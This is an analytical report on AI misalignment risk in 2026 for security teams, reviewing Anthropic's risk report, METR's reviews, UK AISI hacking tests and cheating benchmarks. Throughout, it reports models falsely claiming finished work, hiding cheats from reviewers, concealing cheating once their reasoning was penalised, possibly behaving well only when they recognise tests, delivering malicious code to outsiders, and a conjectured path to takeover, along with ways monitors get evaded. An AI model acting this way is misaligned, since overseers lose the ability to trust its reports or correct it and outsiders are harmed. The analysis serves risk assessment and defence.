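Most of this argument depends on Claim 1, that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities." If that is true, Anthropic would probably have noticed severe misalignment, so not having noticed any is good evidence that there isn't any, but it would be very weak evidence if the claim were false.

Claim 2 depends on whether present models can hide from their overseers, because a model with strong covert capabilities might show only the faults already known in Anthropic's models. Anthropic thinks those faults come from trying too hard to do the task well, and it has seen no sign of a hidden motive. It also concedes that it is inherently hard to detect when a model holds back effort.

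Four arguments support Claim 3. Earlier Anthropic models, trained in similar ways, showed no severe pervasive misalignment. When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the misalignment was easy to spot, although Anthropic became less confident in this argument after the Hugging Face attack. A model that showed no misalignment during training is also unlikely to be misaligned in use. Finally, Anthropic's alignment tests gave any misalignment many opportunities to appear.

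Anthropic doesn't regard any of these as decisive. It says two of them make unknown pervasive misalignment only "somewhat unlikely", and reaches "very unlikely" by combining all four. Combining them is reasonable if they could fail separately. If each independently halved the odds of misalignment, the four together would cut the odds to a sixteenth. But all four depend to some degree on misalignment being visible to the people looking for it. A model that was good at hiding could defeat them all at once, in which case four arguments would be little better than one.

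Claim 4 rests on weaker versions of the same arguments, because a fault that appears only in rare circumstances is easier to miss. It also rests on an argument that depends less on detecting the fault. A model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe through any of the eight pathways, and current models aren't capable enough.

Claim 5 concerns what happens if a model does try. For reversible harm, Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would probably make many attempts, many of them where monitoring operates, and that monitoring would catch at least one, which Anthropic would respond to by fixing the problem. Even a monitor with only a 10% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, has a 96% chance of catching at least one of 30.

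On average, though, nine attempts would get past such a monitor before it caught one. That may be tolerable if Anthropic can undo the damage, but not if a single success could do permanent harm, which is why Anthropic argues separately about irreversible harm. The 96% figure also assumes that the attempts are independent. Copies of a model tend to reason similarly, so a method that gets past the monitor once may do so thirty times. And a model that had information about how it was monitored might make only one attempt, somewhere unlikely to be checked.

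Anthropic acknowledges the dependence. The first limitation it states is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. It also warns that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. It adds that test awareness may be more common than it thinks, which would make test results look better than real behaviour. The report includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment, which could catch mistakes in the reasoning but can't settle Claim 1, because a model with strong covert capabilities could write a reassuring review.

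### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's rating of this risk has risen during 2026, from "very low" in February to "low" in August. In an April update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and said it would have to speed up its work on reducing risks to keep them low. When it changed the rating to "low" in August, Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support the earlier rating.

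The change in wording is small, and security teams shouldn't read much into it on its own. The evidence behind the rating matters more, and parts of it were incomplete. When the report came out, Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions in the British test. It did not publish its analysis of them until 23 October.

The report also disclosed lapses in Anthropic's oversight. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists an instance in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored and unrestricted. It also lists training that exposed the models' reasoning to pressure from grading. This can weaken the protection METR relied on in the spring, because a model may learn to write what the grader rewards. These lapses don't show that a model hid anything, but they make that harder to rule out.

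### METR's review in October

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They described the risk report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

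Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's internal version of the report, and examples withheld from the public version led them to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This fits the exercise earlier in the year in which a METR researcher got past Anthropic's monitors without much trouble. If the monitors are weak and nobody can confirm that training removed the bad aims, the remaining reason to think the risk is low is that the models aren't yet capable enough to do great harm.

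Limited capability becomes a weaker reason for a "low" rating with every new model. Two companies with the same rating could therefore fare very differently when a stronger model arrives. A company with working monitoring may be able to keep its rating, but one that relied only on its model being weak will have to make its case again from the beginning.

It is also getting harder to show that a model's capabilities are limited. In June METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. METR could not use those tasks to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on trends and information from Anthropic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading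 of the report for cybersecurity specialists, notes a similar problem at Anthropic, whose best task-based tests of automated research no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. This evidence shows that evaluators are running short of tasks that models fail, and an argument from limited capability depends on such failures. It doesn't show that Mythos 5 is good at concealment, since a model can be excellent at programming and still be bad at deception.

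The October review has limits too. METR called it "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal report, without the wider access METR had for the November review. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR says it didn't change any of its conclusions during the publication process. METR was mostly judging whether Anthropic's evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion, so its agreement with that conclusion is not an independent measurement of the risk.

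Someone who reads only the public report can't repeat even that exercise. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for outsiders to verify or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions. The withheld examples illustrate the problem, since they made METR think worse of Anthropic's monitoring but nobody else can examine them.

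### What a clean record proves

Both METR and Anthropic cite as evidence the fact that certain bad things have not been found. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the overseers were to find them if they had happened.

Suppose that before looking at any evidence, a team thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned. Imagine 1,000 such models, of which 100 are severely misaligned and 900 are not. Monitoring catches some of the 100 and, to keep things simple, never accuses any of the 900. The team's own model has a clean record, so it must be one of those that monitoring didn't flag. These are invented figures:

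| Share of misaligned models that monitoring would catch | Misaligned models missed | Models with a clean record | Chance that a model with a clean record is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 910 | about 1% |
| 30% | 70 | 970 | about 7% |
| None | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |

If a team with good monitoring finds nothing, the chance falls from 10% to about 1%. With poor monitoring, it falls only to about 7%, so the team has learned very little. A team with no monitoring also finds nothing, but the chance stays at 10%.

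The difference between a remaining chance of 1% and one of 7% is large enough to change a decision. In the earlier illustrative calculation of expected losses, the future case outweighed the present one once the chance of facing such models rose above about 3%. With the same clean log, a team could therefore put its money toward the present case at 1% and the future case at 7%.

The starting estimate also matters. Someone who began at 50% would end at about 9% with the better monitoring and 41% with the worse. A clean record can therefore bring an optimist and a pessimist close together only if both accept that the monitoring is good, and METR doubted that Anthropic's was.

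More time may not make up for poor monitoring. If the monitor had a fresh 30% chance each month of catching a misaligned model, ten clean months would lower the chance of misalignment from 10% to about 0.3%. But the monitor might instead quickly catch three misaligned models in ten and never catch the other seven, because they can evade it. The chance would then stay at about 7% after ten months or ten years. Strong covert capability would produce this second pattern, so a longer record is least useful for ruling out the models that worry people most.

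METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low, partly because weeks of public use had brought no major incident. This record is reasonable evidence against conspicuous harm, such as attacks on customers' systems, but much weaker evidence against a flaw planted in a later model's training data, which might show no effect for months.

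A catch rate also has to account for whether the monitor was running and covering the right activity. A monitor that detects 90% of the misbehaviour in the activity it covers, but covers only a third of what agents do, catches about 30% overall if misbehaviour is spread evenly. Gaps in coverage can last a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and the commentary for cybersecurity specialists adds that Anthropic had not noticed it. Those filters are meant to prevent misuse, not misalignment, but any filter that is switched off raises no alarms, which looks like good behaviour from the outside.

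Searching old records has the same weakness. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic's first search missed the fourth of its incidents because the company wanted to disclose quickly and relied on AI agents for the search. The transcripts the agents overlooked seemed clean until August only because nobody had scanned them.

A team can roughly estimate its catch rate by having someone imitate a misbehaving agent, as METR's researcher did at Anthropic, and counting how often the monitors notice. The result covers only the tricks that person thought of, and a more capable model might find others, so the measured rate is better treated as an upper estimate unless the person had advantages that the model lacks. METR's researcher had a very large advantage because nobody was monitoring the notes.

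### How long the verdicts last

These assessments all cover models that developers have since surpassed. METR's spring report covers models from February and March 2026. Anthropic's report and METR's two reviews of it cover models from July, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, and several companies later released newer ones. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

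The evidence fairly strongly supports placing the models of early and mid-2026 on the present side of the line at a developer that reads their reasoning and investigates what it finds. These models were poor at stealth and needed to write down their plans, and the agents that did cause trouble left a lot of evidence. The placement has much weaker support when the threat is quiet sabotage by a model doing its normal job, because METR's spring verdict didn't cover it and Anthropic's argument about it relies heavily on Claim 1. A team that applies the July verdict to the newest models is assuming that covert capability hasn't grown much since then, although METR forecast in the spring that rogue deployments would soon become more robust.

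An ordinary company can't rely on a developer's verdict either. Anthropic's claim is about models under Anthropic's monitoring, and METR's is about a company that actively investigates and can make a shutdown its highest priority. A firm that never reads its agents' logs will catch almost no misbehavior unless it causes visible damage, so if the firm started with a 10% suspicion, a clean record would leave it at about 10%.

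## Whether correcting today's faults prevents later ones

Developers are working on the faults they can see. If that work also makes later models safer, money spent on present misalignment counts twice, and a team hardly has to choose between present and future. If it doesn't, a developer could fix every known fault and be no better prepared. So it matters whether present and future misalignment are one problem or two. There are three main possibilities:

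- Shared cure: today's faults and later ones have the same causes, and correcting the causes now prevents both.
- Surface cure: the causes are the same, but the corrections remove only the signs that people can see.
- Separate causes: later misalignment comes from something else, such as a goal that a model picks up in training and is still too weak to act on.

They predict different things:

| | What happens as developers correct today's faults | How models behave when they think nobody is checking |
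|---|---|---|
| Shared cure | Faults also become rarer on tasks that nobody trained or tested for | As well as in tests |
| Surface cure | Measured faults become rarer, while unmeasured ones persist or grow | Worse than in tests |
| Separate causes | Today's faults may disappear, but a new kind appears in more capable models | No difference until the new kind appears |

Correcting a fault in today's models may also prevent later faults, or the later faults may have separate causes and appear anyway. These two possibilities can look the same in today's models, so experiments on those models can't fully tell them apart. It is easier to test whether a correction is only superficial, because a superficially corrected model would behave differently outside the situations in which people measured it.

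### Greenblatt's complaint

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Ryan Greenblatt in April 2026, is the fullest account of everyday misbehaviour by someone who works with these models. Greenblatt disagrees with the many people, especially at AI companies, who think current models really try to do what they are supposed to do. He mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on long, difficult jobs where results are hard to check.

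The models often stopped early and claimed to have finished. In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a style of code that would allow interruptions. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones and added no interruptions. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested had not changed. The model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

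Other models helped conceal the cheating. Greenblatt had several agents attack the same problem in parallel, then asked another model to merge their solutions and describe the differences. One solution was a blatant cheat, but the merging model didn't mention it. The model acknowledged the cheat immediately when asked, but Greenblatt had already wasted time improving the merged version. He saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time on some kinds of very hard tasks.

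Having a second copy of the model review the work helped, but misleading write-ups fooled some reviewers, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told them which cheat to look for. He also required the model to go through a checklist and confirm that it had done so before it could stop, but the confirmation was sometimes false. With a lot of tailoring, measures like these resolved about 80% of one aspect of the problem and 50% of another.

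Greenblatt calls this pattern apparent-success-seeking, meaning that the model tries to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other aims. He would consider a human colleague who behaved this way pathologically dishonest, though he warns that the comparison is limited. He suspects that the models have picked up a jumble of habits that scored well in training, mainly because developers grade hard-to-check work badly. He doesn't think the models have a coherent hidden goal or are sabotaging his work on purpose. He never saw an Anthropic model tell a direct and obviously intentional lie, and the models mostly told the truth when he asked.

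This is one person's experience of unusually hard jobs, and Greenblatt admits some of his examples may show a lack of skill rather than misalignment. But his experience fits METR's finding that agents cheat most on hard tasks.

### Why he thinks it matters

Greenblatt gives five reasons to care about a fault that so far mostly wastes people's time:

- It slows safety research more than it slows work on making models more capable, because safety research is harder to check.
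- Developers will probably have to hand safety research over to AI at some point, and that will go badly if the AI does sloppy work that looks good.
- A stronger version of the same tendency could lead to an AI takeover.
- The training that causes it could also produce scheming, in which a model behaves well for now in order to gain power later.
- It is some evidence about how alignment will go in future, and about how careful and candid AI companies will be.

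The fourth reason is that companies could fix only the visible behavior without intending to, because they keep the training methods that produce well-behaved products. Some of those methods may produce honest models, but others may produce models that cheat in training, where cheating is rewarded, and behave well in use. A schemer is one such model, although Greenblatt notes that there are other kinds.

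An appendix written mostly by Alex Mallen describes how an attempt to fix sloppy work by AI models can lead to takeover. A company trains its models on real customers' jobs so that they learn from real results. The models may then learn which cheats go unnoticed, including tampering that has to stay undetected for a long time. Their idea of success becomes broader and longer-term, and once they are capable enough, taking control may be the most reliable way to achieve it. Even if the company has trained its models to report one another, people could recognise the danger and still be unable to stop it.

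This is close to Cotra's story about Alex, except that Greenblatt has seen the first stage in products on sale. The later stages are conjecture. They also depend on how far companies let the results of real work shape training, which is still their choice.

Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it would virtually disappear. Both forecasts are for tasks as hard for the new models as his were for the old ones. But he thought it very likely that similar misalignment would persist on work where experts disagree and checking an answer is nearly as hard as producing it. So even if users have largely stopped complaining by April 2027, that won't show that he was wrong about misalignment on this kind of work.

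### Evidence for a common cause

Minor and serious cheating seem connected. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained older OpenAI models on examples of cheating that did only minor harm. Successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm then rose from 28% to 78%. When the training examples included only tasks without oversight, cheating that required the model to evade oversight still rose from 23% to 50%. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which makes it easier for cheating to spread from one to another.

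*Why do models task game*, a study mainly of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, found that rates of bad behaviour were correlated across different tasks, such as coding and answering questions about a tool that doesn't exist. The correlation might reflect one general tendency to bluff, or it might reflect the developer's priorities, since a company that neglects one fault probably neglects others.

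These results suggest that today's faults and later ones don't have entirely separate causes. But they show bad habits spreading, which doesn't prove that good ones spread as easily. A more useful experiment would be to train a model out of minor cheating and see whether serious cheating also disappears.

The worst future cases may still have different causes from today's faults. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* quotes Anthropic as "fairly confident" that Claude Mythos Preview behaved badly because it was trying to solve users' tasks by unwanted means, not because it had an unrelated hidden goal. If so, fixing that behaviour would not show anyone how to remove a hidden goal. Greenblatt thinks developers will probably build models that reason or store memories in a form people can't read, and says he would worry much more about scheming if they did. A problem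 that began with such a design change might have no earlier version among today's faults.

### Google's training accident

In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a penalty for cheating had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of cheats that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

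Suppose the model cheated 100 times at the start, and that cheating increased as much as the signs of it did. It would then have cheated 126 times by the end. Silent cheats would have risen from 11 to 46, and those the model mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. Although cheating had increased by 26%, an overseer who counted only the cheats the model mentioned would have seen a 10% improvement, and one who searched for suspicious words would have seen a much larger one.

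The penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning its cheating. In a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant.

This is what we would expect from a surface cure, but it is evidence about only one bad cure. The penalty acted directly on the words people were using to detect the fault. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the accident to illustrate why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A better grader that catches cheating in the finished work may have a different effect. Anthropic has also disclosed that grading put pressure on its models' reasoning, so accidents of this kind aren't confined to Google.

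A model may also be able to control its reasoning even if nobody has measured this ability. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at this than all current models, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the test did not exist yet.

### Why did newer models behave better?

Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about how much of a recent improvement in behaviour is due to test awareness, a model's recognition that it is being evaluated.

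After the institute's July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody else and looked at why models held back.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
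| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, but UK AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised that they were being tested.

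The institute has good reason for its doubt. The possibility of an alignment test came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs, but much more often in those of the newer Anthropic models. Models may also be aware of a test more often than their written reasoning shows. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it answered that it was an alignment test 45% of the time.

But Mythos 5.1 would have to recognise almost every test for test awareness to explain the whole improvement. Suppose that it never attacks when it recognises a test, and otherwise attacks 60% of the time, as Mythos 5 did. If it recognised 80% of the tests, it would attack in 12% of runs. To reach 0.3%, it would have to recognise 99.5% of them. That is possible, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, but a mixture of better training and greater test awareness seems more likely.

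The reasons in the table give Anthropic's explanation some support, since the newer models mostly held back because an attack was out of scope or harmful. However, a model trying to pass an alignment test would write the same thing. The reasons are more useful for interpreting GPT-5.5's score. GPT-5.5 scored 0%, the same as Opus 5.5, but it mainly cited practical obstacles, so it might do worse where attacking is easier.

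A second experiment makes the improvement look smaller. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the original incident with up to 16 changes to the model's notes, which made it increasingly clear that the target was a real person outside the exercise. Like Mythos 5, five of the six other models frequently went ahead with attacks that they said, when asked, would harm real people. Mythos 5.1 was one of the five, despite its 0.3% rate in the simulated challenges. Opus 5.5 was the exception, and the researchers think this may be partly because it was more aware of being tested. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in Anthropic's own simulations, severely harmful actions fell from roughly 80% of runs for Mythos 5 to about 30% for Mythos 5.1. That is less than a threefold improvement, compared with 200-fold in the institute's challenges.

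Some models also write that their surroundings may be fake, which can make their behaviour look worse in a test than it would be in reality. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret, because it might be more careful with real people. But Mythos 5 called a real person simulated and attacked anyway, so the researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that nothing is real.

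Researchers could make progress on the dispute by suppressing a model's internal signs of test awareness and rerunning the tests, as they did with Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail scenario. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose, but stayed far below Opus 4's rate in runs where it wrote that the events were real. The two rates come from different methods, but they suggest that much of the earlier improvement was genuine.

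### The optimistic case

Developers have reduced cheating on many tests, and they have done so while making models more capable. One method uses tasks that have no honest solution, so that any pass is a cheat. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of results from Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, gives these rates for impossible coding problems and for impossible tasks on a computer's graphical interface:

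| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no warning | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, told not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Graphical interface, no warning | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Graphical interface, told not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The models' response to instructions is the most encouraging result. Telling Opus 4.6 not to cheat did not help on the graphical tasks, but telling Mythos Preview not to cheat removed most of its cheating. Customers can give such an instruction themselves.

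Independent results from December 2026 are better still. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, using 25 scenarios that the company keeps private so developers can't train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of tests and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%.

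Such wide differences suggest that cheating depends heavily on how a company trains its models. AISI reached the same conclusion from its hacking tests, in which every model sometimes tried to cheat but more capable models did not clearly cheat more. If training determines the rate, developers can lower it. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) includes a quotation saying that low-stakes cheating points to larger problems where the stakes are higher. If that is right, eliminating the cheating should help with those problems too.

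These are real gains for people who use the models for ordinary work. They are weaker evidence that fixing today's faults will prevent later ones, because nobody knows whether they extend to work that graders can't check. For this reason, Greenblatt doubted Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model. Companies improve their scores on the measures they have, and a fixed set of tasks gets easier for each new model, while misalignment shows up mostly at the limit of what a model can do. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) also discusses this danger as "Goodharting", in which a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it.

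Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 rated its behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. But in UK AISI's challenges, Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in 60% of runs, compared with 8% for Opus 4.8. Part of the gap may reflect skill, since Opus 4.8 mostly held back because of practical obstacles and often ran out of space to work in. Still, a customer who relied on the card would not have expected the difference.

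New models don't always improve on earlier ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than OpenAI's two earlier models. Gray Swan's test measures different behaviour, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% rate on its ordinary tasks doesn't show that OpenAI has fixed the problem.

### What follows for work on present faults

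If the same cure works for today's faults and later ones, correcting today's is also the best available preparation for the later ones. Developers should then concentrate on causes, above all on training that rewards work for looking good. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) takes this approach in part, by naming biased reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task as faults to correct.

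A surface cure can increase the damage. In the earlier illustrative calculation, present models made 20 harmful attempts, the team caught 19, and the expected loss was $2.95m. Suppose a correction halves the attempts to 10 but makes them harder to see, so the team catches only eight. With two missed instead of one, the expected loss rises to $4.4m. The team would see eight incidents in its log instead of 19 and would probably think the correction had worked.

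A developer can guard against this by keeping some tests out of training and by checking finished work for cheats that don't appear in the model's reasoning. Greenblatt thinks safety researchers should leave ordinary software faults to the companies, which have commercial reasons to fix them, and work on tasks that are very hard to check. That makes sense for researchers, but a company whose agent falsely reports that it finished a backup still needs somebody to fix the fault.

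If later misalignment has separate causes, correcting today's faults prevents only present losses. That may well be reason enough to correct them, but preparing for later models then needs its own research and budget, and a falling rate of cheating in today's models is no reason to cut either.

The evidence suggests that cheating and overreach share causes, and that fixes for them carry over only partly. There is much less evidence about hidden goals. Developers should therefore expect some future benefit from correcting present faults, but count it only where the improvement also appears in tests not used in the correction.

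## How security teams should divide their effort

Correcting today's faults protects only partly against later ones, so a team with a limited budget sometimes has to choose between them. The obvious method is to work out which risk is larger and spend on that one first. But what a team buys is measures, and it may have no affordable measure that does much about the largest risk. Four things should decide what it pays for next:

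- Loss averted per dollar: how far a measure lowers the expected loss from every risk it affects, divided by its cost.
- Lead time: how long the measure takes to put in place. A team can postpone a change that takes an afternoon, but it has to start early on one that takes two years.
- Reversibility: whether anyone could undo the harm. Permanent harm deserves more spending than its average cost suggests, because the team gets no second attempt.
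- Who is best placed to act: a company usually can't retrain its model, and a developer can't decide which of a customer's files an agent may open.

### An illustrative spending decision

Suppose a team is choosing between two measures that cost the same. One is access limits, which reduce what its agents can reach. The other is specialised preparation, such as training investigators to recognise deliberate concealment, which helps only against models that can evade oversight.

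The figures are invented, and the losses come from the earlier illustrative calculation. Present models have an expected loss of $2.95m. Future models would have an expected loss of either $5.05m or $100.05m, and the team gives them a 10% chance of arriving in the planning period. Access limits cut the present loss by 40% but the future loss by only 10%, on the assumption that a more capable model would bypass most of them. Specialised preparation cuts the future loss by 30% but doesn't reduce the present loss.

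| | If the future loss is $5.05m | If the future loss is $100.05m |
|---|---|---|
| Present expected loss | $2.95m | $2.95m |
| Future expected loss, at a 10% chance | $0.51m | $10.0m |
| Averted by access limits | $1.23m | $2.18m |
| Averted by specialised preparation | $0.15m | $3.0m |

The ranking flips because $1.18m of the gain from access limits comes from present models and doesn't depend on future losses. Specialised preparation averts no present loss, but it averts 30 cents of every dollar of expected future loss, against 10 cents for access limits. It therefore matches access limits only when the expected future loss reaches $5.9m, which at a 10% chance means a loss of $59m if future models arrive. With the smaller loss, access limits avert more even if future models are certain to arrive ($1.69m against $1.52m).

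The smaller risk can also be the better one to spend on. If the team lowers its estimate of the chance of the $100.05m case from 10% to 5%, the expected future loss is $5.0m, still well above the $2.95m from present models. Yet access limits would avert $1.68m, while specialised preparation would avert only $1.50m.

The order of spending also depends on cost. Suppose access limits cost $0.5m and specialised preparation costs $1m. In the $100.05m case, access limits would avert $4.36 of losses per dollar spent, and specialised preparation would avert $3.00. Both would be worth buying, but access limits should come first.

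The estimate of the present loss may also be too low, given how late people discovered the 2026 incidents. If the team catches only half of present attempts in time, that loss is $20.5m, and access limits avert about $9.2m in the $100.05m case, three times as much as specialised preparation does. A team that wants to improve its estimate should therefore start by finding out how many attempts it currently misses.

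The percentages are also guesses, though some are easier to check than others. A team can test the 40% by reviewing its past incidents to see which ones tighter permissions would have stopped. It has no such incidents for the 30%, which is a reason to do specialised preparation in small steps, starting with whatever takes longest. Record-keeping belongs among the first steps, because a team can't log an agent's actions after the fact.

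### Attacks by people using AI

Security teams also have to divide their effort between misalignment and ordinary attackers. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), describes attackers who combine ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploit is new. But AI finds those weaknesses much faster, so a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years "can be found in minutes". The agency says good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen.

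Japan's privacy regulator received fewer than 200 data breach reports a month from April to June, then 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for all of September, so the daily rate rose about fivefold, from 10 in September to 52 in early October. Most of the October breaches (588) affected fewer than 100,000 people each, but four affected more than 10 million.

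These are counts of breaches, and nobody has said how many involved AI. Nippon.com reports only a general belief that many did. It also notes that one attack on a cloud provider can affect several customers, so 830 reports may come from fewer than 830 attacks. On the other hand, Xinhua says the figures exclude financial and telecommunications firms.

The American warnings are more definite about AI but give no totals. On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) described campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. The title sounds more alarming than it should because, as Skinner explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026), an executive order directs the agency to write "super intelligence" instead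 of "artificial intelligence".

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has also responded to numerous such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators, according to its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). A CISA spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected (Greig, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, 2026).

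Nobody has comparable figures for misalignment, and METR's catalogue of 44 cases was never a full count. Comparing those cases with reported breaches probably exaggerates the difference, because Japanese companies must report a breach within days of discovering it, whereas an agent that fakes a test result may leave no victim to complain. Even so, attackers are very likely the larger danger to most organisations today, because they deliberately seek out data, while misaligned agents have mostly cheated at their work.

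Teams can still work on misalignment while the attacks continue, because some of the same measures help with both. The FBI recommends replacing permanent machine credentials with short-lived ones that cover a single task, and setting up systems to cut off compromised accounts automatically. It also says that internal AI tools that read outside material, such as emails or invoices, must not be able to make payments or change records without human validation. These measures would also limit a misaligned agent. But taking systems off the public internet does little about an agent that already has a valid account inside the network.

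The overlap can change the spending decision. In the $100.05m case, specialised preparation was worth about $0.82m more than access limits. But if the same team also expects to lose $5m to attackers, and access limits would cut that loss by more than about 16%, access limits become the better purchase again.

Attackers may also become harder to detect. The NCSC describes current AI-driven attacks as noisy and therefore easy to spot, but warns that future tools may prioritise stealth. A team that relies on noticing clumsy behaviour is exposed to both risks, so better detection is more valuable than it would be against either one alone.

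### Ordinary companies

Few companies will ever run hacking tests like the ones behind the 2026 incidents. Security executives interviewed for *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026) accepted that the incidents may not apply broadly to businesses that don't test advanced hacking models. But one of them, Kristin Lowery of Optiv, called the behaviour "a repeatable risk pattern" rather than a one-off flaw. Large safety teams failed to contain these agents, and most businesses don't have such teams.

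The executives' advice is fairly modest, even though they sell security services and so have a reason to make the problem sound urgent. Rocky Giglio, whose company helps customers find their agents and log what they do, says the answer is "almost too simple, which is good security practice". Lowery considers visibility the largest gap, because many organisations have no reliable list of where their agents operate, which identities they use, what data they can reach and what they can do. Pez Nikpour of Slalom adds that companies don't always decide who owns an agent, so nobody is accountable when it causes trouble.

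Security teams should therefore start by listing the company's agents and naming an owner for each. The list prevents no loss by itself, but a company can't limit the access of an agent it has forgotten about. The next step is to limit each agent's permissions. For example, the company could give the sales-report agent weekly totals and remove its access to the customer table. That would take a few hours and prevent the overnight copy, whatever its cause.

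An agent's speed matters as well as its access. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse with further actions based on it. An agent that repairs servers could do this without having a harmful goal. Limiting how many changes it can make before a person reviews them would help against mistakes, misaligned models and attackers.

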